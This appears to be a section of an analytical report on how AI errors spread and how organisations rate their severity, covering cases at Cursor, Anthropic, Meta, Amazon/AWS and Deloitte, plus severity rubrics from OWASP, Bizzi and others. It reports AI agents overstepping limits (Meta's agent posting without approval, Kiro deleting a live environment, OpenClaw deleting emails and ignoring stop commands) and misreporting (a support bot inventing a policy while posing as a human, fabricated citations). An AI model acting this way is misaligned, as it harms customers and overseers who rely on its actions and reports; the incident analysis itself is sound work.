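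The exchange appeared on Reddit and Hacker News, which are popular with programmers. According to dev.ua, readers took it as official confirmation that the policy had changed, and several announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. They had little reason to doubt it because, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes, an invented policy looks just like a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel. A count of Sam's emails would have underestimated the blast radius, because people who had never contacted support also read the false rule.

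According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and told users they were free to use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register's report, adds that Cursor refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The logouts apparently came from a software bug on slow connections, which the company fixed. The bot's reply had made this minor problem look like a deliberate restriction on paying customers.

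In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) was less impressed with the response and called it "too little, too late". She describes a wave of cancellations, but the evidence is users' own reports, and nobody has published a count. Some of those users may have stayed once they learned that the policy was false. Others were angry that a bot had posed as a person called Sam, which correcting the policy would not have addressed.

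### Finding and compensating the people affected

Cursor could at least post its correction where the rumour had spread, but a company that has given wrong answers in thousands of private chats first has to find out who received them.

In the earlier example, the shop's assistant gave 420 customers the 60-day refund limit over three weeks, and their conversations are among 8,400. Reading all 8,400 to find those customers would take 140 hours at a minute each, or £2,100 of staff time at £15 an hour. If one in ten of the 420 makes a late return and the shop loses £50 on each, compensating them would also cost £2,100.

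A keyword search would be cheaper but less reliable. The shop could also skip the search and accept every late return on purchases from the affected period. It would refund some people who had never spoken to the assistant, but it would avoid disputes over screenshots.

This works only because the error favored customers, who come forward to claim what the assistant promised. If the assistant had told them the limit was 14 days instead of 30, someone with a 20-day-old coat might keep it. The shop would never hear from her, and would have to contact customers itself to correct the error. Moffatt and Giacomelli both complained because a chatbot had offered them more than the company wanted to give. Errors that cost customers money without their noticing are probably more common than the published cases suggest.

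The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate. If 20 of the 420 customers stop using the shop, and each would have brought in £40 of profit a year, the shop loses £800 a year without knowing why. Arguing with a customer can increase the loss. In National Magazine, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether Air Canada would have been better off settling with Moffatt, though he added that outsiders did not know whether it had tried. The airline's refusal to pay a few hundred dollars made its chatbot an example in articles about AI errors for years.

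### When only some answers get worse

Anyone could check the answer from the chatbot in the Moffatt case against a webpage. Reach is harder to measure when a system still works but gives somewhat worse answers to some people. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a failure of this kind, in which three separate bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

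| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Poorer answers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; first fix on 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| A software change exposed a hidden compiler bug | The most likely next word sometimes vanished from the options | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

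The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The share of users affected is much higher than the initial share of requests because most people send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. The chances were not independent, however, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. This concentrated the errors on fewer people, who were affected much more than the average suggests.

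A company can therefore describe the same fault accurately in ways that sound very different. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's status page, which referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The 30% figure might have been more informative to a programmer who repeatedly got poor code. The misdirected share also varied by where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

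Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

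Noise can hide a fault like this. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the model normally gets 80% right. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions. Even if the model got all four wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point, and chance alone could easily move it that much.

The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. These rules protect customers but make the shop's method of searching old chats much harder to use. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Willison welcomed the detailed explanation but thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable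 hit".

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three product changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, to shorten long waits. It later called this trade-off wrong, and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that caused Claude to repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive as a result. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of Claude's code. It removed the instruction four days later, after one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

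Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code, but their use did not reveal these faults at first, partly because an experiment running only inside the company made the memory bug harder to reproduce. Releasing a tool to employees first can protect customers only if employees use the same version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

Nolan (2026) had reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* by 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. The company then reset usage limits for all subscribers, including those who had noticed nothing wrong. It did not say how many users the faults had affected, and it did not need that number to reset everyone's limits.

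### Are customer-facing errors always worse?

Many errors that reach customers do almost no damage. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD who couldn't reach a human got its chatbot to criticise the company. Fortune (2024) reports that the chatbot called itself "useless" and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* describes a Virgin Money chatbot that scolded a customer for using the word "Virgin". Both companies looked silly, but neither chatbot's answer gave the customer a reason to spend money or make a decision they would regret.

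The PocketOS agent, by contrast, deleted a live database and its backups. If a company automatically gave every customer-facing error a high severity tier, it would wake its engineers for an error like the Virgin Money chatbot's, while an internal agent with far more dangerous permissions might get less attention.

Customers can also expose an error quickly, because there are many of them and they complain in public. The false device rule lasted only hours after it reached Reddit. Public complaints work best when the answer is plainly wrong and somebody at the company can recognise the error at once. They worked much less well for Anthropic, whose users noticed a change but could not identify its cause.

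A typical wrong answer to a customer probably does very little harm. Famous cases are a poor guide to typical harm, since wrong answers that customers ignore rarely make the news. But a system that is usually harmless can still give an answer with serious consequences. Someone who believed Aesthetify's chatbot might have chosen a doctor for a cosmetic procedure because of a qualification he did not have, and a refund would not reverse the harm if the procedure went badly.

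## Errors in internal tools that spread beyond their users

Mistakes by an AI tool that only a company's staff use can still harm its customers. An employee may act on the tool's advice, the tool may have permission to change live systems, or its text may go into a document for people outside the company. All three have happened at large companies since 2025, though the companies often dispute how much the AI contributed to the damage.

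### Wrong advice on a staff forum at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which broke the story, cited internal communications and an incident report in reporting that a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that systems containing sensitive company and user data were then open to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports over two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest tier.

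Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder, the company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports Meta's further claim that the data did not leave the company. Outsiders can't check any of this, and a lack of evidence is reassuring only if Meta kept good records of who opened what during those two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) describes both the advice and the exposure as having "reportedly" or "allegedly" happened.

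According to Futurism, Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes. This may be a fair point about blame, but it makes the incident harder to prevent, because removing the agent's access to sensitive systems would not have stopped it. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

In February, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described how an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails against her clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop. Read-only email access would have prevented the deletions.

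The forum agent did have one important permission, which was to post to the forum. If it had only been able to show the engineer a draft, the engineer would have had a chance to reject it, but might still have missed the error, as reviewers often do. Posting directly removed that check and showed the answer to people who had not asked the agent anything and might not know what information it had used. Until someone removes the post, anyone who searches for the same problem could also follow its advice.

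According to The Decoder, the post was labeled as AI-written, but the label evidently did not prevent the incident. That fits the finding by Blanchard and colleagues that general warnings have weak effects, since readers can't tell from such a label which step is wrong.

The same instructions could have been harmless if the employee following them had been unable to change access to sensitive data. A company estimating the blast radius of an internal AI adviser therefore has to consider both what the adviser can do by itself and what the employee with the most access who might believe it could do.

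### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, an engineer in Amazon's retail business also followed bad advice from an AI tool. Amazon said the tool had inferred the advice from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's website and app had several outages around then, and Amazon and the press disagree about how far AI was responsible for them.

The most detailed figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. NDTV summarises them, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what shoppers experienced in the longer outage.

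| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers experienced | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Six hours without checkout, prices or account information |
| Reported loss | About 120,000 orders | 6.3 million orders |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q | A change to the live site that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

The 2 March outage, which the documents link to Q, accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost on the two days. NDTV's explanation of the much larger loss on 5 March doesn't mention AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment". Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, connects Amazon's AI tools with that week's run of outages, including the one on 5 March, but doesn't describe any specific role for AI in the 5 March outage.

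Still, 120,000 lost orders is a lot for a fault that one internal tool contributed to. The 2 March fault also produced about 1.6 million errors, or roughly 13 for every lost order. Some shoppers probably saw several errors, and others may have bought the product despite them. Amazon's real loss could be smaller than 120,000 orders, because some people will have come back the next day.

Complaints would have been a poor guide to the scale of the larger outage. According to Fortune, more than 22,000 users reported a problem to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, or roughly one report for every 290 orders lost on 5 March.

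#### Two accounts of the same week

Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. It calls the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon's statement doesn't date the incident, but it was probably the 2 March outage, the one that press reports link to Q.

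The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a 10 March meeting where managers reviewed the outages. According to Roytburg, the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established good practices and safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon told Fortune that the meeting was a routine weekly review.

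These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's count of one covers outages within about a week, whereas the deleted line covered more than half a year. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than "AI-written code". An engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then types the command himself has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Something like this may have happened with the wiki.

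The deletion proves little, because Amazon may have removed either an embarrassing truth or an early guess that turned out to be wrong. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. But the phrase "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because by Amazon's own description the engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool.

#### The 90-day reset

According to NDTV, Treadwell announced temporary rules for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. Amazon assigns the Tier-1 label based on a system's importance, before anything goes wrong, and uses a separate label, Sev 1, for its most severe incidents.

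For 90 days, engineers would need two people to review any change to one of these systems. They would also have to record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the measures were meant to protect the most critical parts of the site while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards. Treadwell wanted those safeguards to include both fixed rules and AI agents.

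Accounts also differ on whether the rules single out AI. Tom's Hardware, relying on press accounts of Treadwell's email, reports that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Its denial is consistent with the 90-day reset, which covers changes to important systems whether a person or an AI suggested them, but not with the rule Tom's Hardware describes.

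A rule based on the system being changed seems better than one based on the use of AI. It would have applied both to the change on 5 March, which skipped the approval process, and to the engineer who trusted the wiki. Engineers also wouldn't have to decide whether a change counts as "AI-assisted" when they have only asked a tool a question.

Two reviewers may not help much with bad advice, though. If each independently catches 40% of faulty changes, together they catch 64%. But if both check the change against the same outdated wiki, they will make the same mistake, so the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Correcting or deleting the old page would take less work than adding a second reviewer, and it would help everyone who uses the page as well as the AI tool. Amazon says only that it has "addressed the issue" and updated its internal guidance.

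### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In the Meta and Amazon retail cases, a person carried out the harmful step. An agent with enough permissions can carry out such a step itself, as reportedly happened at AWS in mid-December 2025.

The agent was Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon both uses and sells. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as GeekWire reports, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the system ran on. This interrupted the system, AWS Cost Explorer, for 13 hours in mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending on cloud services.

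In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect core services such as computing and storage, and led to no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

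| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Engineers let Kiro act without intervening, and it deleted the environment | Someone had set up a role with the wrong access |
| How serious it was | A 13-hour interruption, "small but entirely foreseeable" | A brief and "extremely limited" event |
| Whether it had happened before | Yes, an AI tool had been involved in another recent disruption | No second event affected AWS |

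Amazon evidently had a second incident, and the disagreement about it was partly over whether it happened at AWS. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees linked the incident to Amazon's Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

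Amazon and the employees who spoke to the press both have reasons to tell the story as they do. Amazon sells these tools, so reports that they cause outages are bad for its business. The employees were anonymous, and Jacobs describes scepticism among staff about a company goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Still, there is little doubt that Kiro had more access than it should have had and that it used that access.

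Jacobs reports Amazon's explanation that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions. So one wrong setting was enough to bypass a sensible safeguard. Wang and colleagues describe the same kind of inherited access.

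Amazon is right that the harm was small. A customer in China who could not view a spending chart for half a day lost very little, and AWS had a far more disruptive 15-hour failure two months earlier. But the outcome depended on what Kiro was working on. If the same mistake had given it access to a customer database, recreating the environment would not have restored the data. Amazon seems to accept some version of this argument, since it says it reviews such incidents whatever their effect on customers.

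After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This should help with mistakes by people as well as agents. Jacobs says the company also gave staff more training in using its AI tools, which is a slightly odd response if AI's involvement was really a coincidence.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a smaller case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Grigorev explained that, because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. The automation erased the network, the services and a database containing years of course data. AWS support staff helped him restore the data.

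Grigorev had made the setup mistake, so "user error" would be an accurate label here too. He also wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. Claude Code can be set to ask permission before certain actions, and with those settings on, he might have noticed that the agent was about to delete the real site.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

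Some AI errors reach people outside an organisation through its finished work. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework and its IT system. The review was meant to help the department assess problems with a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it on its website that month.

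The errors emerged seven weeks later. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). An official sent a journalist's questions to Deloitte on 22 August and asked for an answer by the end of the day, according to emails and letters released under freedom of information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

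According to the journalist, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited a journal article that appeared not to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had used Carney's article to support principles for designing software, but the journalist said the article argued against excessive conditions in social security. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

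#### How the errors got in

The department had agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to help analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to complete and format citations, and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes". Deloitte said these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

Nobody treated formatting footnotes as a risk, perhaps because it sounds like clerical work. The client had assessed the business case for using AI on the code, but the errors came from another use of AI that Deloitte had not told it about. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

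Staff at Deloitte and the department could have found the problem before publication by looking up the books. But neither organisation had a system that would stop working because of a false footnote, and looking up every footnote is tedious. An invented title by a real scholar in the right field also gives little reason for suspicion.

#### Correction and refund

Deloitte first apologised for what it called poorly transcribed citations. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, complained in her letter of 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She demanded immediate repayment of the contract's final instalment of A$97,587.11, because the department had paid it for a report that was supposed to meet professional standards.

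On 26 September, Deloitte sent a corrected version after a review under its chief risk officer. The firm had amended the footnotes and reference list, revised the summary of the court case, and added a note on the AI tools that the department had approved for the technical work. The letter describes no similar note about using AI for citations. The revised report appeared on the department's website on 3 October, 13 weeks after the date on the original.

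CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original price of about A$440,000. The refund doesn't cover the time the department's staff spent on the problem or the damage to either organisation's reputation.

Deloitte said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. This could well be true, because a false footnote about welfare law need not affect an analysis of computer code. But references let readers check an argument without trusting its author. Rishniw warned that the errors could undermine the report's substance and credibility, and a reader who finds that one cited book does not exist has good reason to doubt the rest.

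### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, the AI's output went first to an employee or into a company's own systems, and the harm came when it spread from there.

| Case | What the AI produced | How the effect spread | Who bore the risk or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advice on a staff forum | An employee with access to sensitive systems followed it | People whose data unauthorised staff could see |
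| Amazon retail | Advice from an outdated wiki | An engineer followed it and affected the retail site | Shoppers and Amazon |
| AWS Cost Explorer | A decision to delete an environment | Kiro had its operator's permissions | AWS customers in mainland China |
| Deloitte | Citations and a case summary | Staff put them in a client's report | The department and the report's readers |

A company that sorted its AI tools by audience would have put all four under "internal". It could have learned more by asking what happens to each output after the first person reads it.

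Each error could have been stopped at a different point. At AWS, narrower permissions for Kiro would have been enough. At Meta, it would have helped to limit what the employee could change alone and what the agent could post. Deloitte needed someone to look up the references before the report went out, because permission settings would not have caught the error.

The errors also lasted for very different lengths of time. Meta's exposure ended after about two hours and the AWS interruption after 13, whereas Deloitte's invented books stayed in a public report for weeks before anyone pointed them out. A longer duration increases the number of affected readers in the expected-harm formula, even though the AI produced the faulty text only once. Anyone who saved the original report may still have the false references.

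These incidents became public because they happened at famous companies and employees, an academic or journalists drew attention to them. They show that internal errors can spread widely, but not how often. Most wrong advice on staff forums probably wastes a few hours of someone's time and has no wider effect.

### Could a human have made the same mistakes?

Amazon's main defence in the Kiro case was that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. This is a serious objection to treating these incidents as AI errors, because engineers deleted live systems and colleagues gave each other bad advice long before AI agents existed.

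The objection is correct about the maximum damage. If a role allows someone to delete an environment, the effect on customers is the same whether a person or an agent deletes it. Narrow permissions and a second reviewer also protect against mistakes by either. NDTV's account of the 5 March outage supports Amazon here, because it attributes the far larger loss to a failure to follow the approval process.

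But an error that a human could make may still become more frequent with AI. Nolan cites a report by CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code, on 470 proposed changes to open-source software, in which AI-written changes had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. This figure is only a rough indication, because CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result and an "issue" may be too minor to cause an outage.

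People may also make more changes when an AI writes them. In a hypothetical example, a company's engineers make 1,000 changes a month without AI, and 1% of them, or ten, are faulty. With AI, they make 1,500 changes a month, and 1.7%, or about 26, are faulty. A human could have made any of those mistakes, but the company now has more than twice as many to catch.

It may also catch a smaller share of them. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, though it fits the experiments in which reviewers relaxed after seeing good work. Review can still succeed. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice president of AI, described AI-written code that looked valid but would have brought down a company's database because it rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. The company did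 not roll the code out, so this was a near miss.

Good review also takes a lot of time. In a survey by the cloud company Fastly that Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. The people best able to catch the errors seem to be spending the most time on them, and rules such as Amazon's two-person review will add to their work.

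Some of the mistakes are also ones a person might have avoided. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may see when someone last edited it, or notice that it mentions a system the company no longer uses. An AI tool can turn the same page into a confident answer without those clues. A colleague might have known the page was out of date, or at least said he wasn't sure.

The objection applies least to Deloitte's footnotes. A tired consultant could easily misspell a title or give the wrong page number, the kind of error "poorly transcribed" suggests. He would be much less likely to make up two plausible books by a real scholar and cite one of them on five pages. If he did, his employer would probably call it misconduct.

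To settle the matter for Kiro, we would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions and task would have deleted the environment. Amazon says a human could have done it, which is surely correct but doesn't establish how often that would happen. A fair test would compare serious incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, for systems of similar importance. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports include this comparison.

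An incident can involve both user error and AI error. By the definition used here, the wiki advice was an AI error because it was wrong, even if the engineer should have checked it. Kiro's deletion was also an AI error if it went beyond what the engineers wanted, even though Kiro had permission to make it. The person who set up the role also made a mistake.

How a company labels an incident affects what it can learn from it. If Amazon records the Kiro interruption only as a misconfigured role, an engineer who later searches for incidents involving AI won't find it. After a few years of such labeling, the records would show almost no outages caused by AI, whether or not that was true. Recording the person's mistake and the AI's part in it separately would keep these incidents searchable and let Amazon test its claim that the AI's involvement was a coincidence.

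## How organisations assign a severity tier

A severity rubric is a set of written questions and rules for assigning an incident a tier based on its facts. An on-call responder may have to apply it within minutes, before anyone knows the cause or how many people the error reached. Two people with the same facts should arrive at the same tier. Whether they do depends on which facts they have to consider and how they combine them.

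### The facts behind a rating

Rubrics for AI errors mostly draw on six facts. For the shop's assistant, which told customers they had 60 days to return a purchase instead of 30, these facts might look like this.

| Input | The wrong refund limit |
|---|---|
| People affected | 420 customers, if nobody notices for three weeks |
| Kind of harm | Money spent on returns that the shop will not accept |
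| Customer exposure | Customers read the answer without a staff check |
| Permissions | The assistant can answer questions but cannot issue refunds |
| Reversibility | The shop can accept the late returns, at a cost |
| Still happening? | Yes, until somebody corrects the assistant or switches it off |

The number of people affected is hard to settle. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. Neither question has an agreed answer. If the shop's staff log every wrong answer separately, they will have 420 minor incidents and no serious one, so it makes more sense to group wrong answers that share a cause.

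Percentages can mislead too. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a tianpan.co blog post for software engineers, distinguishes scattered errors from errors that hit every conversation of a certain kind. Under its taxonomy, a false answer in 0.3% of conversations may be normal noise, but one that appears whenever a prompt follows a particular pattern is a sev-1, however few people it affects. Such a pattern helps engineers find the cause, but it is a poor measure of harm. At 2,000 answers a day, a 0.3% error rate still affects six customers a day, and each may lose as much as someone whose error was part of a pattern.

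The kind of harm can matter more than the error rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed at 80% of their tasks. When one fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to correct. The other permanently deletes shared documents twice and overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to rebuild.

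Whether the error is still happening affects urgency more than severity. By the time an academic spotted Deloitte's invented references, waking an engineer that night would have achieved nothing, but the error was still serious for the client.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Under the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, a team scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on five dimensions and uses the highest score as the overall rating. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists these dimensions as the AI's functioning, the integrity and confidentiality of data, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort of repair. In OWASP's example, an incident that scores 4 for data and only 1 or 2 for everything else is critical. The scale runs the opposite way to SEV numbers, where a lower number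 is more severe.

With this method, mild scores cannot offset a serious one, but a single careless score can decide the rating. If a hurried rater wrongly gives a 4 one time in ten on each of the five dimensions, and these mistakes are independent, about 41% of lesser incidents will be rated critical. The method also rates an incident with one 4 the same as an incident with five.

A weighted sum uses every score, so a single scoring error matters less, but several mild harms can outrank a serious one. With equal weights, an incident that scores 4 for leaked data and 1 on the other four dimensions totals 8, while an incident that scores 2 on all five totals 10. The team could give data more weight, but it would have to decide in advance how many mild harms are as bad as a leak.

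Adding scores also requires assuming that the steps between them are equal. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) warns against this assumption when analysing the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents from 1 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. The ratings put incidents in order, but they do not show that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 4 and 5. A single level can also cover very different amounts of harm. On the five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level includes financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion.

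A matrix is a grid with, for example, the number of people affected along one side and the harm to each person along the other. Suppose that when customers lose between £10 and £100 each, a shop rates the error SEV 2 if it reaches more than 1,000 people and SEV 3 if it reaches fewer. An error that costs 990 customers £90 each (£89,100 in total) is then SEV 3, while one that costs 1,010 customers £11 each (£11,110) gets the more severe rating of SEV 2. Moving the boundaries creates the same problem elsewhere in the grid. A grid with two sides also leaves out permissions and reversibility.

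Taking the highest score seems the best of these methods for choosing a response in the first few minutes. If it rates an incident too high, a few people lose some sleep, and the team can lower the tier later. Weighted sums make more sense for comparing a year's incidents, when nobody has to act on the result immediately.

### Bizzi's four tiers

Few companies publish the severity scales they use to rate AI errors, and the public examples often come from vendors. One of the more complete examples is *AI incident management* by Bizzi, a Vietnamese company whose software automates accounts payable, the processing and payment of suppliers' invoices.

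| Tier | Definition | Bizzi's examples | Response time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV1 | Core function lost or sensitive data leaked | AI chat shows one customer's data to another; all AI features down | Under 15 minutes | Customer service team immediately; board within 1 hour |
| SEV2 | Major degradation or risk of spread | Accuracy in extracting data falls below 90% on a common template; someone triggers the kill switch | Under 1 hour | Affected customers within 4 hours |
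| SEV3 | Local fault with a workaround | More false outputs in one use case; delays in one region | Under 1 business day | Team lead handles it; weekly report |
| SEV4 | Cosmetic | A confidence colour displays wrongly in one browser | Under 1 week | Added to the list of future work |

Meeting either condition in the SEV1 definition is enough, so Bizzi's ladder works much like OWASP's highest score without the arithmetic.

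The on-call engineer confirms the problem, chooses the tier and opens a ticket. For SEV1 and SEV2, the team can use a kill switch that disables the AI feature while the link to customers' business software keeps running. The team saves the logs and prompts, applies a temporary fix (usually reverting to an earlier model) and tests it before restoring the service. SEV1 and SEV2 incidents require a written review of the cause, the lessons and what to tell customers. The board receives SEV1 reviews within 30 days.

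Bizzi gives two deadlines for telling customers about a SEV2 incident. Its severity ladder allows 4 hours, but a separate list of disclosure commitments allows 24 hours. The same list allows 4 hours for SEV1, counted from when staff confirm the incident. An engineer handling a SEV2 at night would have to guess which deadline applies, although Bizzi wrote the ladder so that staff would not have to improvise under pressure.

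Two of the SEV2 examples could also understate an incident's severity. The kill switch is part of the response, so a team that hesitates to use it might keep the incident at a lower tier. The accuracy threshold gives every mistake the same weight. If the software reads 95% of 1,000 invoices correctly, it stays above the threshold, but one of the 50 errors could turn a £1,000 payment into a £10,000 one.

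The shop's refund error would probably be a SEV3 on this scale because false outputs have increased in one use case. Staff would have one business day to respond, and the assistant would mislead about 20 more customers in that time.

### How other ladders compare

*AI Incident Response Plan* (Leung, 2026) proposes four severity tiers for financial firms. Leung founded RiskTemplates, which sells incident response templates, and her tiers are general advice rather than one firm's actual practice. Sev-1 covers active harm to customers, regulatory violations, systemic risk and discriminatory outputs at scale. Sev-2 includes significant drift (a gradual loss of performance) and bias that staff confirm in tests outside the live system. Sev-3 covers isolated errors and those that affect a single customer, and Sev-4 covers cosmetic problems.

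Bizzi, Leung and OWASP all set a 15-minute deadline for their most severe tier, but for different actions. Bizzi's staff must respond within that time. Leung wants immediate containment and executives notified within 15 minutes. OWASP's example allows up to 15 minutes to start containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. A customer comparing suppliers would therefore learn little from a promise of "15 minutes for critical incidents".

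Leung treats internal errors as much less serious than customer-facing ones. She rates a false statement as Sev-3 in an internal summary tool but Sev-1 in a loan disclosure to customers. A 2% fall in accuracy is Sev-4 in an internal forecasting tool, but might be Sev-2 in a consumer lending model if it pushes decisions past fair-lending thresholds. The lower ratings make sense only if the output stays internal, and Deloitte's invented references did not.

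Microsoft also publishes severity classifications for AI systems, but they are for rating vulnerabilities, which are flaws someone could exploit, so staff could not use them directly to rate a wrong answer a customer has already received.

### Severity floors and downgrading

A severity floor is a minimum tier for a certain kind of incident, regardless of the other facts. On Leung's ladder, an error that affects one customer is normally Sev-3, but a confirmed false output to a customer in a regulated context is automatically Sev-1. If a bank's chatbot tells one borrower the wrong interest rate, this floor raises the incident from Sev-3 to Sev-1. That is reasonable, since the chatbot may have told other borrowers the same thing.

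Leung sets three other minimum severity tiers. An incident is Sev-1 if a model's outputs for legally protected groups differ by more than two standard deviations. It is at least Sev-2 if a regulator asks about a specific output, or if the model's performance stays outside its limits for three monitoring cycles in a row.

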